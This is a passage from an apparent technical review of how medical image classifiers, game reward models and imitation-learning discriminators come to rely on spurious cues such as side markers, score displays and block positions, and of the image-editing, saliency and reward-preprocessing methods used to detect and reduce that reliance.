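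Networks trained on the first set did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers trained networks on the Spanish set and tested them on the first, so taking both classes from one region had not removed the problem. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain the drop.

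To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers trained two generators, one to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive ones and the other to do the reverse. Each generator was trained against another network that learned to tell its output from real images of the target class. The generators were also penalised if converting an image to the other class and back did not restore the original. The researchers did not specify which features to change. The generators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19, but they also often added or removed the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and they changed the brightness of the image borders.

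The classifiers reliably assigned the translated images to the new class, but lungs, letters and borders had all changed together, so this result doesn't show which change mattered. The researchers therefore exchanged only the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one (changes of −5.63 and +13.85 in log-odds). None of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, and the reported $p$ of 0.005 for the negative image implies that only four raised its score more. In another negative image, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show how strongly a cue can change the output but not how often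 it determines the classification.

The study also found cues that, like chest drains, an external test can miss. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well at new hospitals as at the old ones, and patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both data sets. These cues may therefore account for some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained came from signs of disease and how much from cues present in both data sets.

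### Removing pacemakers, drains and rulers

Cutting and pasting works for letters in a corner but not for a pacemaker, which overlaps the ribs and lungs. Weng and colleagues removed pacemakers with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. Their method adds noise to a real X-ray until some of the detail is gone, then removes the noise step by step. At each step, a classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty on pixel differences keeps it close to the original.

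The noise covers the whole picture, so the generator could easily redraw the ribs and lungs as well. To prevent this, in the second half of the steps the method compares its current estimate of the finished image with the original, and marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, along with a margin around them. Let $M_t$ be 1 at the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The image at step $t$ then becomes

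$$x_t' = M_t\, x_t^c + (1 - M_t)\, x_t$$

where $x_t^c$ is the edited image and $x_t$ is the original with the same amount of noise. The edit survives inside the mask, and the original returns everywhere else. Nobody has to draw the mask, which the method recalculates as it goes. Speed matters too, because an audit needs hundreds of edits. On face photographs, a batch of five took 14 seconds, against 219 for the earlier method on which this one builds.

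Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a known amount of bias to check that the measurement tracks real reliance. In the most biased sets, every image showing the disease also contained the cue, and in the balanced sets half did. They then edited the images in a balanced test set.

| Cue and diagnosis | Diseased training images with the cue | MAD | Mean fall in score when the cue is removed | Mean rise in score when the cue is added |
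|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

For all three cues, the changes grew with the bias in the training data. The most biased classifiers had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same bias, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on balanced ones. This drop also suggests that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, but it doesn't show which one. If patients with pacemakers also tended to have text printed on their X-rays, the AUROC would fall in the same way whether the classifier used the pacemaker or the text.

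The pacemaker classifier trained on balanced data still had a MAD of 0.12, although its mean changes were close to zero. The edits evidently moved individual scores up and down even when the pacemaker did not help predict the disease. A MAD of 0.12 is therefore close to the background level for this edit and is not evidence that the classifier relies on pacemakers.

The drain results show the opposite problem, where a small change in the diagnosis may mean that the edit failed. Removing drains lowered the most biased classifier's score by only 0.04 on average, while adding them raised it by 0.22. One likely reason is that the generator did not remove the drains completely. In a separate check of edit quality, removal changed the confidence of the classifier that detects the cue by about 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. Researchers therefore need to check that the edit changed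 the cue before they interpret the result.

### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

The suspected cue can also be another disease. If pneumonia often accompanies fluid in the lungs, a network trained to recognise both may raise its pneumonia score whenever it detects fluid. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod to test for this. It adds a finding to an existing chest X-ray from a short written prompt. It combines a chest X-ray generator with a public image-modification model, and neither needed further training.

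Two readers examined 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays. They judged 745 (93%) realistic. For six of the findings, the requested change appeared in 89 to 99% of cases. Emphysema appeared in only 76% and lung nodules in 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped both from later tests. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the realism rating too high.

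The researchers then gave pairs of original and edited images to four existing networks. They converted each score to a percentile among that network's scores for the whole collection, because the networks use their scales differently. In ElixrB, a foundation model from Google, adding other findings raised the scores for pneumonia and for oedema (fluid in the lungs) by 58 to 75 percentile points. The scores from Ark+, another foundation model, changed least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

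Some of those rises may have been correct, because RoentMod often added findings that nobody had requested. The readers saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the images where RoentMod had added another finding, and in 92% when that finding was oedema. Cooke and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing the networks' outputs with how often the readers had seen each extra finding. The evidence of shortcuts is stronger for findings that RoentMod rarely added unprompted.

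They also trained a new network on 65,315 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. If a synthetic image's prompt had not requested a finding, they set the label for that finding to the rate at which the readers had seen it in images of that kind. On held-out NIH images, the new network's AUROC was 3 to 19 percentage points higher than that of a public network trained only on real NIH X-rays. On a Spanish collection, it was 1 to 11 points higher for five of the six findings and slightly lower for lung masses. Foundation models trained on far more data still did better on the Spanish collection.

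It isn't clear that these gains came from removing shortcuts. The largest improvements on NIH images were for oedema (0.77 to 0.96) and hernia (0.88 to 0.99), the rarest findings, with 268 and 191 scans in the researchers' whole NIH selection. Thousands of synthetic examples could have helped simply by showing the network more cases. The comparison network also came from another group, so the two networks differed in more than the edited images. Repeating the editing test gave more direct evidence, as most of the rises in predictions for unrelated diseases had disappeared. But the test images came from the same generator as the training images, and the new network had the opposite fault: it tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edit had added only one.

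### Training on edits and checking with a separate generator

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tried to avoid that circularity by using one generator for the training images and another for the test. Their generators receive the image and a short list of facts about it: the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, and whether there is an effusion (fluid around the lungs). To edit an image, the generator first works backwards from the image and these facts to a code for everything the list leaves out, such as the shape of the ribs. The researcher then changes one fact, and the generator produces a new image from the altered list and the same code.

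Training such a generator usually takes a large, well-labelled collection of images. Xing and colleagues instead adapted one that had been trained on another hospital's X-rays, a step they call specialisation. After adaptation with only 5% of the NIH images, the generator successfully changed the beam direction in 99.3% of test images, compared with 68.4% for one trained from scratch on the same 5%.

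The suspected cue was the direction of the X-ray beam. Technicians usually take the X-ray from behind if the patient can stand and from the front if the patient is weaker, so direction can be related to disease. The researchers built ten training sets in which direction predicted effusion more and more strongly. In the most extreme set, 81% of the images taken from behind showed an effusion, against 0.6% of those taken from the front. As the bias grew, the share of classifications that flipped when the generator changed the direction rose from 11% to 47%. As a control, the researchers mirrored the images, shifted them slightly or altered their colours, and the flip rate for these changes stayed flat. The AUROC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout, so a developer could not have told from it that the classifier relied on direction.

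In a separate experiment, Xing and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by adding copies of the training images with the beam direction changed. They compared this with duplicating under-represented images and with ordinary augmentation (random cropping, rotation and colour changes). All the treated sets were the same size. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped when the second generator changed the beam direction.

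| Effusion cases taken from behind | No treatment | Duplicated images | Ordinary augmentation | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| 75% | 0.253 | 0.307 | 0.263 | 0.101 |
| 95% | 0.593 | 0.468 | 0.655 | 0.115 |

Under the strongest bias, training on edited images reduced the flip rate from 0.593 to 0.115, close to its level without bias. The 0.593 figure had a standard deviation of 0.197 over five training runs, but the reduction is more than twice that. Ordinary augmentation did not help, presumably because cropping and rotating an X-ray don't change the beam's direction through the body.

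The treatment made the classifiers less dependent on direction but not much better at finding effusions. Treated classifiers trained with the strongest bias had an AUROC of 0.712 on real images, compared with 0.703 for untreated classifiers trained with the same bias and 0.841 for untreated classifiers trained without bias. The most biased set contained only 31 effusion cases taken from the front, and edited copies of other patients' images evidently did not make up for the shortage.

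### Why a heat map is not enough

Saliency maps are a more common way to inspect a classifier than editing images. A saliency map colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the output, typically by calculating how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Making one doesn't require an image generator or a cue specified in advance. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find possible spurious cues, including the side markers and the shoulders, before they edited any images.

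A map doesn't show which feature at the marked location the classifier uses. A bright patch over the chest may mean that the classifier uses the pacemaker or the outline of the heart behind it. Cooke and colleagues also point to earlier findings that some maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, which suggests that these maps partly trace the edges in the picture.

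Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps expose a cue that the person looking does not already suspect. They planted one of three cues in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had not assigned to the class $j$ containing the cue, and measured

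$$\Pr\big[\hat{y}(x^c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big]$$

This spurious score is a one-directional flip rate. Models above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue and models below 0.1 as normal.

When the tag was in the picture and the researchers knew to look for it, the maps usually highlighted it. They were much less reliable for the blurred background. They also gave false positives, often highlighting the tag for normal models that ignored it. Compared with a map that highlighted only the tag, the normal models' maps scored 0.41 to 0.63 on the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

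Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, people who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4. People who also saw saliency maps gave a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty model. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and used a different tool, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines in advance.

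Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than people can see. They criticise the similarity measure because it scored maps of pure noise almost as high as ideal ones. They instead trained a program to decide from a single map whether the model behind it relied on a planted cue, using 140 models for training and 60 others for testing. On drawings of simple shapes, the program was right 72 to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy rose to 84 to 90% on images of the affected class that lacked the cue. This is good evidence that the information exists, but it offers little help to someone auditing a single classifier, because the program has to be trained on models with a planted cue, and an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't build that training set.

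### Where edits can mislead

Edits often change more than the cue. In a general test, Xing and colleagues' generator successfully changed the beam direction in 99.6% of images, but a separate classifier's result for effusion matched the original in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches must be that classifier's own errors. When six such classifiers were used to estimate how often the same edits had succeeded, their estimates differed by up to 18 percentage points, although they ranked the generators in nearly the same order. Other mismatches may have occurred because the edit damaged the signs of disease. Weng and colleagues' mask limits such damage when the cue is a pacemaker, but it can't help with beam direction or age, because changing either alters the whole image. Cooke and colleagues add that an edit may leave traces a human reader can't see.

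Researchers can test for such traces by having the generator reproduce an image unchanged and checking whether the verdict flips. Xing and colleagues measured how closely such copies resembled the originals, but their audit's control used mirroring and colour changes, which leave no generator traces. The best evidence against this explanation is the 11% flip rate of the classifier trained without added bias. The same generator edited that classifier's test images, so traces and damage alone are unlikely to account for most of the 47%.

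When features are causally linked, it isn't always clear what holding everything else fixed should mean. Heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so an X-ray with added fluid and a normal heart depicts an unusual patient. A model that raises its enlarged-heart score in response is using an association that holds in most hospitals, but this is still a shortcut if the task is to report what the image shows. Xing and colleagues write down the assumed causes and let the researcher choose which effects to hold fixed. In their example, they assume that an effusion makes a patient less mobile, and so more likely to have an X-ray from the front. The researcher can add the effusion and either keep the direction fixed or let it change too. For testing a cue, only the fixed version isolates what the classifier responds to. Both versions depend on the list of causes being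 complete, and Xing and colleagues concede that images and labels alone cannot confirm this.

A generator can also share the bias it is supposed to expose. If nearly every pacemaker in its training data belonged to a patient with an enlarged heart, it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, and the resulting drop in score would look like reliance on the pacemaker. Such an association may well explain the enlarged hearts that RoentMod added unrequested. Weng and colleagues reduced the risk by training the classifier that steers their medical edits only on patients with the disease, so that it could not learn to use the disease as a sign of the pacemaker. They also note that a cue is usually easier to recognise than a disease, which makes an unbiased cue detector easier to train than an unbiased diagnostic model. Xing and colleagues' use of two generators guards against a classifier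 that has only learned one generator's quirks, but it protects less well against shared bias because both generators learned from NIH images.

None of these precautions helps with a cue that nobody thought to edit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Few people would look for a shortcut in sharpness, and a saliency map cannot pinpoint it because it is not confined to one part of the image. The study found the difference using networks that each respond to one chosen image property, so someone still had to think of testing sharpness. Weng and colleagues point out that such searches show which cues a data set contains, but not whether a particular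 classifier has learned to use them.

The paired generators of DeGrave and colleagues come closest to finding cues without a list of suspected ones, because they alter whatever separates the two classes. A person must still notice the differences between the images and decide which are medically irrelevant. That person could easily miss a slight change in sharpness, and then nobody would make the edit that tests whether the classifier relies on it.

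## Game reward models that read the scoreboard

Editing images can also show what a reward model relies on. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) audited reward models for a small grid world and two Atari games. They used saliency maps to guess which part of the picture mattered, then changed that part and recorded the model's new output. Unlike the medical researchers, they could also train a policy on a faulty model and see how well it played.

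Michaud and colleagues trained each reward model by regression to predict the true reward at every step of games played by an expert policy. The game's own program supplied these rewards, so they contained no human labelling errors. The researchers expected this to produce more accurate reward models than learning from people would, but they still found models that computed something other than the true reward.

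### A grid world with one goal

In the grid world, an agent has to reach a goal block that appears at random in the top left or bottom right. The network receives two 11-by-11-pixel greyscale images, $s$ from before a move and $s'$ from after it. The true reward is 1 if the agent in $s'$ covers a goal block that was visible in $s$, and 0 otherwise.

The saliency maps showed that the network's output was much more sensitive, as measured by its gradient, to pixels in the later image, $s'$, than to pixels in the earlier one, $s$. This was surprising because an agent standing on the goal hides it, so only $s$ shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule that needs only $s'$, which is to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere and 1 if none is.

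The two rules give the same result on every move in this game, because the game has only one goal block and the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it. The researchers made three test cases by hand to distinguish the rules.

| Edited scene | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one of them | 1 | close to 0 |
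| Many goal blocks added | 1 | a large negative number |

All three outputs contradict the true rule. The third also shows that the guessed rule was only approximately right. That rule predicts 0 for any picture with a visible goal, but the output apparently keeps falling as more goal blocks appear.

### The score display in Seaquest and Breakout

In Seaquest the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies, and in Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The reward models for these games received the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had to output 1 when the player had just scored and 0 otherwise.

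Single pixels matter little in game images, so Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps instead of gradients. They blurred one small region at a time, which hid the exact positions of objects there and their movement between frames, and recorded how much the reward model's output changed. The output depended most consistently on the area around the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest.

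The difference comes from when each game updates its display. Seaquest changes the displayed score in the same step as it gives the reward, so a network that receives several frames in a row can detect that the score pixels have changed without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, which is too late to help predict the current reward, so the network had to use the ball.

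The researchers then removed the score from the screen without retraining the models. The Breakout model still output 0 or 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became far noisier.

Other researchers had already suspected this cue. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues painted over the score in all seven of their Atari games because a network could have trivially inferred the reward from it. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives in every game, along with several other displays in particular games, including the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Hiding the meter probably had a drawback, since the submarine has to surface before its air runs out and the meter shows when. Michaud and colleagues added evidence that a network does use the score when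 it is visible.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested how well saliency maps explain the behaviour of policies rather than reward models. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment.

One of their own tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, possibly because the policy used the score to guide its route. Amidar is deterministic, so the score can indicate how far along a familiar route the player is. This differs from the Seaquest shortcut, where the display showed the number that the network had to predict.

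Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that let them set the score directly, so the rest of the screen still looked natural. They changed the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The experiment used 50 samples and covered the first 1,000 steps. Play got worse by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, so the displayed score did affect the policy. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same course in every version. For one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change in play and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly highlighted the score as something to test, but they were little help in predicting how much damage each change would do.

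Some of that damage may have come from unfamiliar pictures, since a score that starts at 3,000 and falls never occurs in normal play.

### When a wrong reward still trains a good policy

Even a large change in a reward model's output may have little effect on the policies trained on it. Michaud and colleagues took the grid-world model that rewarded the absence of a visible goal and used it in a new version of the game with goals in both corners. Its outputs were wrong throughout. It gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the correct reward was 1, and slightly negative values everywhere else. Yet policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct reward.

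A policy depends on how the rewards of different actions compare, not on their absolute size. If the model's output away from the goals is always $-\varepsilon$, for some small positive number $\varepsilon$, then it equals

$$\hat{R} = \varepsilon R - \varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the true reward. Reaching a goal is still better than not reaching one, by $\varepsilon$ instead of 1. If the episode ends at the goal, the small penalty on every other step also encourages the agent to get there quickly.

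Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, describe two kinds of change that never alter which of two policies is better. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state $s$ and adds the discounted change in that number to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

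Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the value of the starting state $s_0$ remains, and the policy doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. (If episodes can end, $\Phi$ has to be 0 in the final states.) Rewards that look completely different at every step can therefore have the same best policy. But a small change can alter the best policy, for instance by swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states.

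This makes measures such as the mean absolute difference harder to interpret for reward models than for medical classifiers. Doubling all the scores produces a large difference but doesn't change the best policy. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they flag important changes along with many harmless ones.

The Atari results are less clear. The researchers trained policies for 10 million steps, either on the game's true reward or on the output of a reward model trained with the score visible. The table shows the true reward each policy earned.

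| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The Seaquest model relied mainly on the displayed score, but a policy trained on it with the score hidden still earned 540, 24% less than with the score shown. Hiding the score cut the earnings of the policy trained on the true reward by 47%. The true reward doesn't depend on the display, so that loss must have another cause, perhaps the policy's own use of the screen or chance differences between training runs. The Breakout model relied on the ball and predicted rewards correctly with or without the score, but policies trained on it earned less than 40% as much as those trained on the true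 reward.

These figures support only limited conclusions. The study reports one number per condition, with no measure of spread and no comparison with a policy trained on a constant or random reward. A constant positive reward already favours staying alive, and a submarine that survives longer probably scores more, so the score of 540 doesn't show how much useful information remained in the noisy output. The grid-world result is much stronger evidence that a wrong rule can train a good policy.

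### When the luck runs out

A reward model that relies on a spurious cue keeps working as long as the agent can produce the cue only by earning the true reward. In the original grid world, the agent can make the goal disappear only by standing on it, and in Seaquest, it can change the displayed score only by scoring points.

Michaud and colleagues describe a change to the grid that would make the learned reward differ from the true reward. They add an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would then be about 1 on every later step, while the true reward would stay at 0. If an episode lasts at most 20 steps and ends when the agent reaches the goal, a policy that got to this object on its third step would collect a total learned reward of about 18, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

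The researchers did not build this version of the game, but Kalra and Brown later measured a similar failure in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023). They used CartPole, where a cart moves along a track and has to keep a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch. Their reward model received the cart's position and the pole's angle as numbers, so the cue was not visual. The model learned from comparisons of random play, where the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far, and it came to reward an upright pole while largely ignoring the cart's position.

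A policy trained on this reward earned the maximum of 200 when the cart started in the middle of the track, as it usually does. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted stretch, the policy earned 7.7, while a policy trained on the true reward earned 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the policy's performance from the usual start gives no sign that the reward is wrong.

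### Later audits of image-based rewards

Few researchers have followed up the Atari audit directly. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, describe the work of Michaud and colleagues as the only earlier attempt to interpret rewards learned by deep networks, but Brown and colleagues had published occlusion maps of their Atari reward models in 2019. With the score hidden, their Seaquest model responded mostly to nearby enemies and the submarine, and their Breakout model mostly to the remaining bricks.

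Kalra and Brown used the same Atari data with a reward model that is easier to inspect, a small decision tree in which each fork sends an image left or right and each endpoint gives a reward. To find out what a fork had learned, they sorted game images by how strongly it sent them left and looked at the two extremes. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks, and they found no sign that it detected the ball hitting one. The gaps record earlier hits, much as the score does, but masking them would remove the game itself. Like the score in Seaquest, they are a fairly safe cue in normal play because the agent can remove bricks only by hitting them.

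The tree for Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, had a more harmful fault. It gave a high reward to images where a shot was about to hit a ship and none to images where the ship had just exploded. Exploding ships and losing a life both produce a yellow flash, which probably explains the fault. Policies trained on the trees moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. The inspection had revealed the fault before any policy was trained.

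Policies trained on an ordinary network, built by Brown and colleagues' method, also never fired. They averaged 323 points, whereas Brown and colleagues had reported 3,336 for the same method and game. The earlier figure was the best of three runs and came from a different training algorithm and longer training, so the faulty reward may be only part of the reason the later policies played so badly.

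Another approach is to freeze a finished reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch. This can expose a bad reward that the original policy's good behaviour had hidden. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried this briefly on reward models that received game images. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied it more closely with a simulated running robot and numerical inputs. Training the original policy for longer alongside the reward model improved that policy, but new policies trained on the finished reward did worse. The likely reason is that most of the later comparisons showed good running, so the model learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

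The other tools have had only limited tests. Jenner and Gleave search for the simplest reward equivalent to the learned one, which removes harmless differences before inspection. This worked well on rewards they had deliberately complicated. Learned rewards remained noisy, which suggests real errors, but the tests covered only a grid world and a simple car-control task. Wehner and colleagues generate alternative courses of action from the same starting point and compare their rewards. Unlike a hand-made image with many goals, each alternative is something the agent could actually do. They tested the method on one reward function in one grid world, with a neural network in place of a human reader.

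*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a robotics study, automates part of the audit. Its reward model scores computer-generated videos of what a robot would do if it carried out a proposed series of actions. A second model, the auditor, is trained on cases where the robot did carry out the actions, and it estimates the risk that a score is too high. Its inputs include the reward model's predictions and measures of the video's quality. The auditor can flag a suspect score without anyone naming a cue in advance, but it doesn't identify which feature of the video caused the error.

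## Imitation rewards that recognise the demonstrator by irrelevant objects

Adversarial imitation takes its reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell images of an expert's demonstrations from images of the agent's attempts. Researchers use the method when they have recordings of someone doing a task but no true reward for it. The discriminator can tell the two sets of images apart by recognising the expert's gripper or the objects that happened to be on the table.

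### How a discriminator becomes a reward

The discriminator $D$ takes an image $s$ and outputs its estimated probability that the image came from the expert. Training makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{expert}}\big[\log D(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{agent}}\big[\log(1-D(s))\big]$$

The first term favours high outputs on the expert's images and the second favours low outputs on the agent's. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turn the output into the reward

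$$R(s) = -\log(1-D(s))$$

which is close to 0 when the discriminator is sure that the agent produced the image, and grows without limit as $D(s)$ approaches 1. The two networks train together. The discriminator learns from the agent's latest images, and the agent learns to get higher rewards.

If $p_E(s)$ and $p_A(s)$ are the frequencies of an image among the expert's and the agent's recordings, the ideal discriminator outputs $p_E/(p_E+p_A)$, so the reward is $\log(1+p_E/p_A)$. Now split the image into features $u$ that matter for the task and features $v$ that don't. If the two are independent within each set of recordings, the ratio is a product:

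$$\frac{p_E(s)}{p_A(s)} = \frac{p_E(u)}{p_A(u)} \times \frac{p_E(v)}{p_A(v)}$$

Suppose the gripper is holding a block in 90% of the expert's images and 10% of the agent's. If nothing else differs, an agent image earns 2.30 with the block held and 0.11 without. Now suppose the gripper also looks light-coloured in 99% of the expert's images and 1% of the agent's. An agent image with a dark gripper then earns 0.087 with the block held and 0.001 without. Holding the block still earns more, but the difference has shrunk from about 2.2 to 0.09. A real network may not even rank the two correctly, because once it separates the expert's images from the agent's by colour, it has little error left from which to learn about the block.

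The discriminator relies more on the colour as the agent improves. When the agent holds the block in nearly 90% of its images, the first ratio is close to 1 and the block no longer helps the discriminator, while the colour helps as much as before. The agent can't repaint its gripper, so its reward stops depending on what it does, as with a wall that is always blue.

However, a flat reward can arise without a spurious cue. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that a discriminator can become overconfident early in training, when the agent's movements are still very unlike the expert's. According to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), perfect discrimination leaves the agent with a nearly constant reward. An experiment has to separate these explanations, as the one by Żołna and colleagues largely did.

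### A dark gripper and two extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues simulated two robot arms, a Kinova Jaco with one camera and a Sawyer with two. The cameras produced 64 by 64 pixel images. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. The simulator gave a true reward of 1 for every step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode. The researchers used this reward only to evaluate the imitation agents, which never received it.

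In one experiment the task was to lift a red block, and the expert's gripper differed in colour from the agent's. The researchers compare this with the scratches and wear that change a real robot's appearance after the demonstrations are recorded. The agent trained with an ordinary discriminator got worse at lifting. The discriminator's training images already had random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, but these affect the whole image, so the gripper probably still stood out from the rest of the scene.

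The other experiment did not change the robot but added a blue and a green block to the table. For agents trained with the ordinary discriminator, the best average return in the first 12 hours of training was about 30 with the extra blocks, compared with about 165 without them. The discriminator was perfectly accurate because it had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. An agent starting from a new random arrangement could not produce an image that the discriminator would classify as the expert's, however well it lifted.

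Further results support this explanation. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly and uses no reward, worked about as well with the extra blocks as without, so the blocks had not made lifting itself much harder. In the second test, called the seeded control, the agent's training episodes began from block arrangements taken from the demonstrations. The reward model could no longer recognise the expert by the positions of the extra blocks, and the agent did much better, even though it was still evaluated on new arrangements.

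The third test used 25 demonstrations that the discriminator had not trained on. The discriminator gave the training demonstrations scores approaching 1 but scored the new ones below 0.5, classifying a human expert's images as the agent's. The new demonstrations revealed the cue because they didn't repeat the memorised positions. They would not have revealed reliance on the gripper's colour, which would be the same in every new demonstration, just as testing on new patients from the same two hospitals did not reveal the cue that the pneumonia networks used.

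To estimate the worst case, the researchers also replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every agent image a reward of 0. Agents trained this way earned roughly half as much on plain lifting as agents trained with the remedy below, and less than 5 when the extra blocks were present. They still learned something on plain lifting, presumably because their training data included the demonstrations, which carried the reward of 1.

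### Unlearning what separates the first frames

The remedy, TRAIL, uses images that show no progress on the task. At the very start of an episode neither the expert nor the agent has done anything yet, so a discriminator that can tell their first frames apart must be using something irrelevant. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of expert images $s_E$ and agent images $s_A$ from whole episodes, and compute the ordinary objective $G(s_E, s_A)$.
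2. Draw a second batch, $\hat{s}_E$ and $\hat{s}_A$, from only the first 10 frames of the expert's and the agent's episodes. These frames form the constraining sets.
3. Measure how often the discriminator correctly identifies the source of the images in the second batch.
4. If this accuracy is at least one half, subtract the objective for the second batch, which trains the discriminator to get those images wrong. If it is below one half, leave the second batch out.

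In symbols, the discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E, s_A) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E,\hat{s}_A) \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A)$$

The switch at one half matters because a discriminator that got every early frame wrong would still be using the cue, only in reverse.

Żołna and colleagues combined this with stopping episodes early. Once the agent has lifted the block, its images look like the expert's, and the discriminator can tell them apart only by spurious differences. They therefore ended an episode when the discriminator's score had stayed above that episode's median for 10 steps in a row. This kept images of the finished task much more common among the expert's recordings than among the agent's. Stopping after a fixed number of steps also worked, but the right number varied between tasks.

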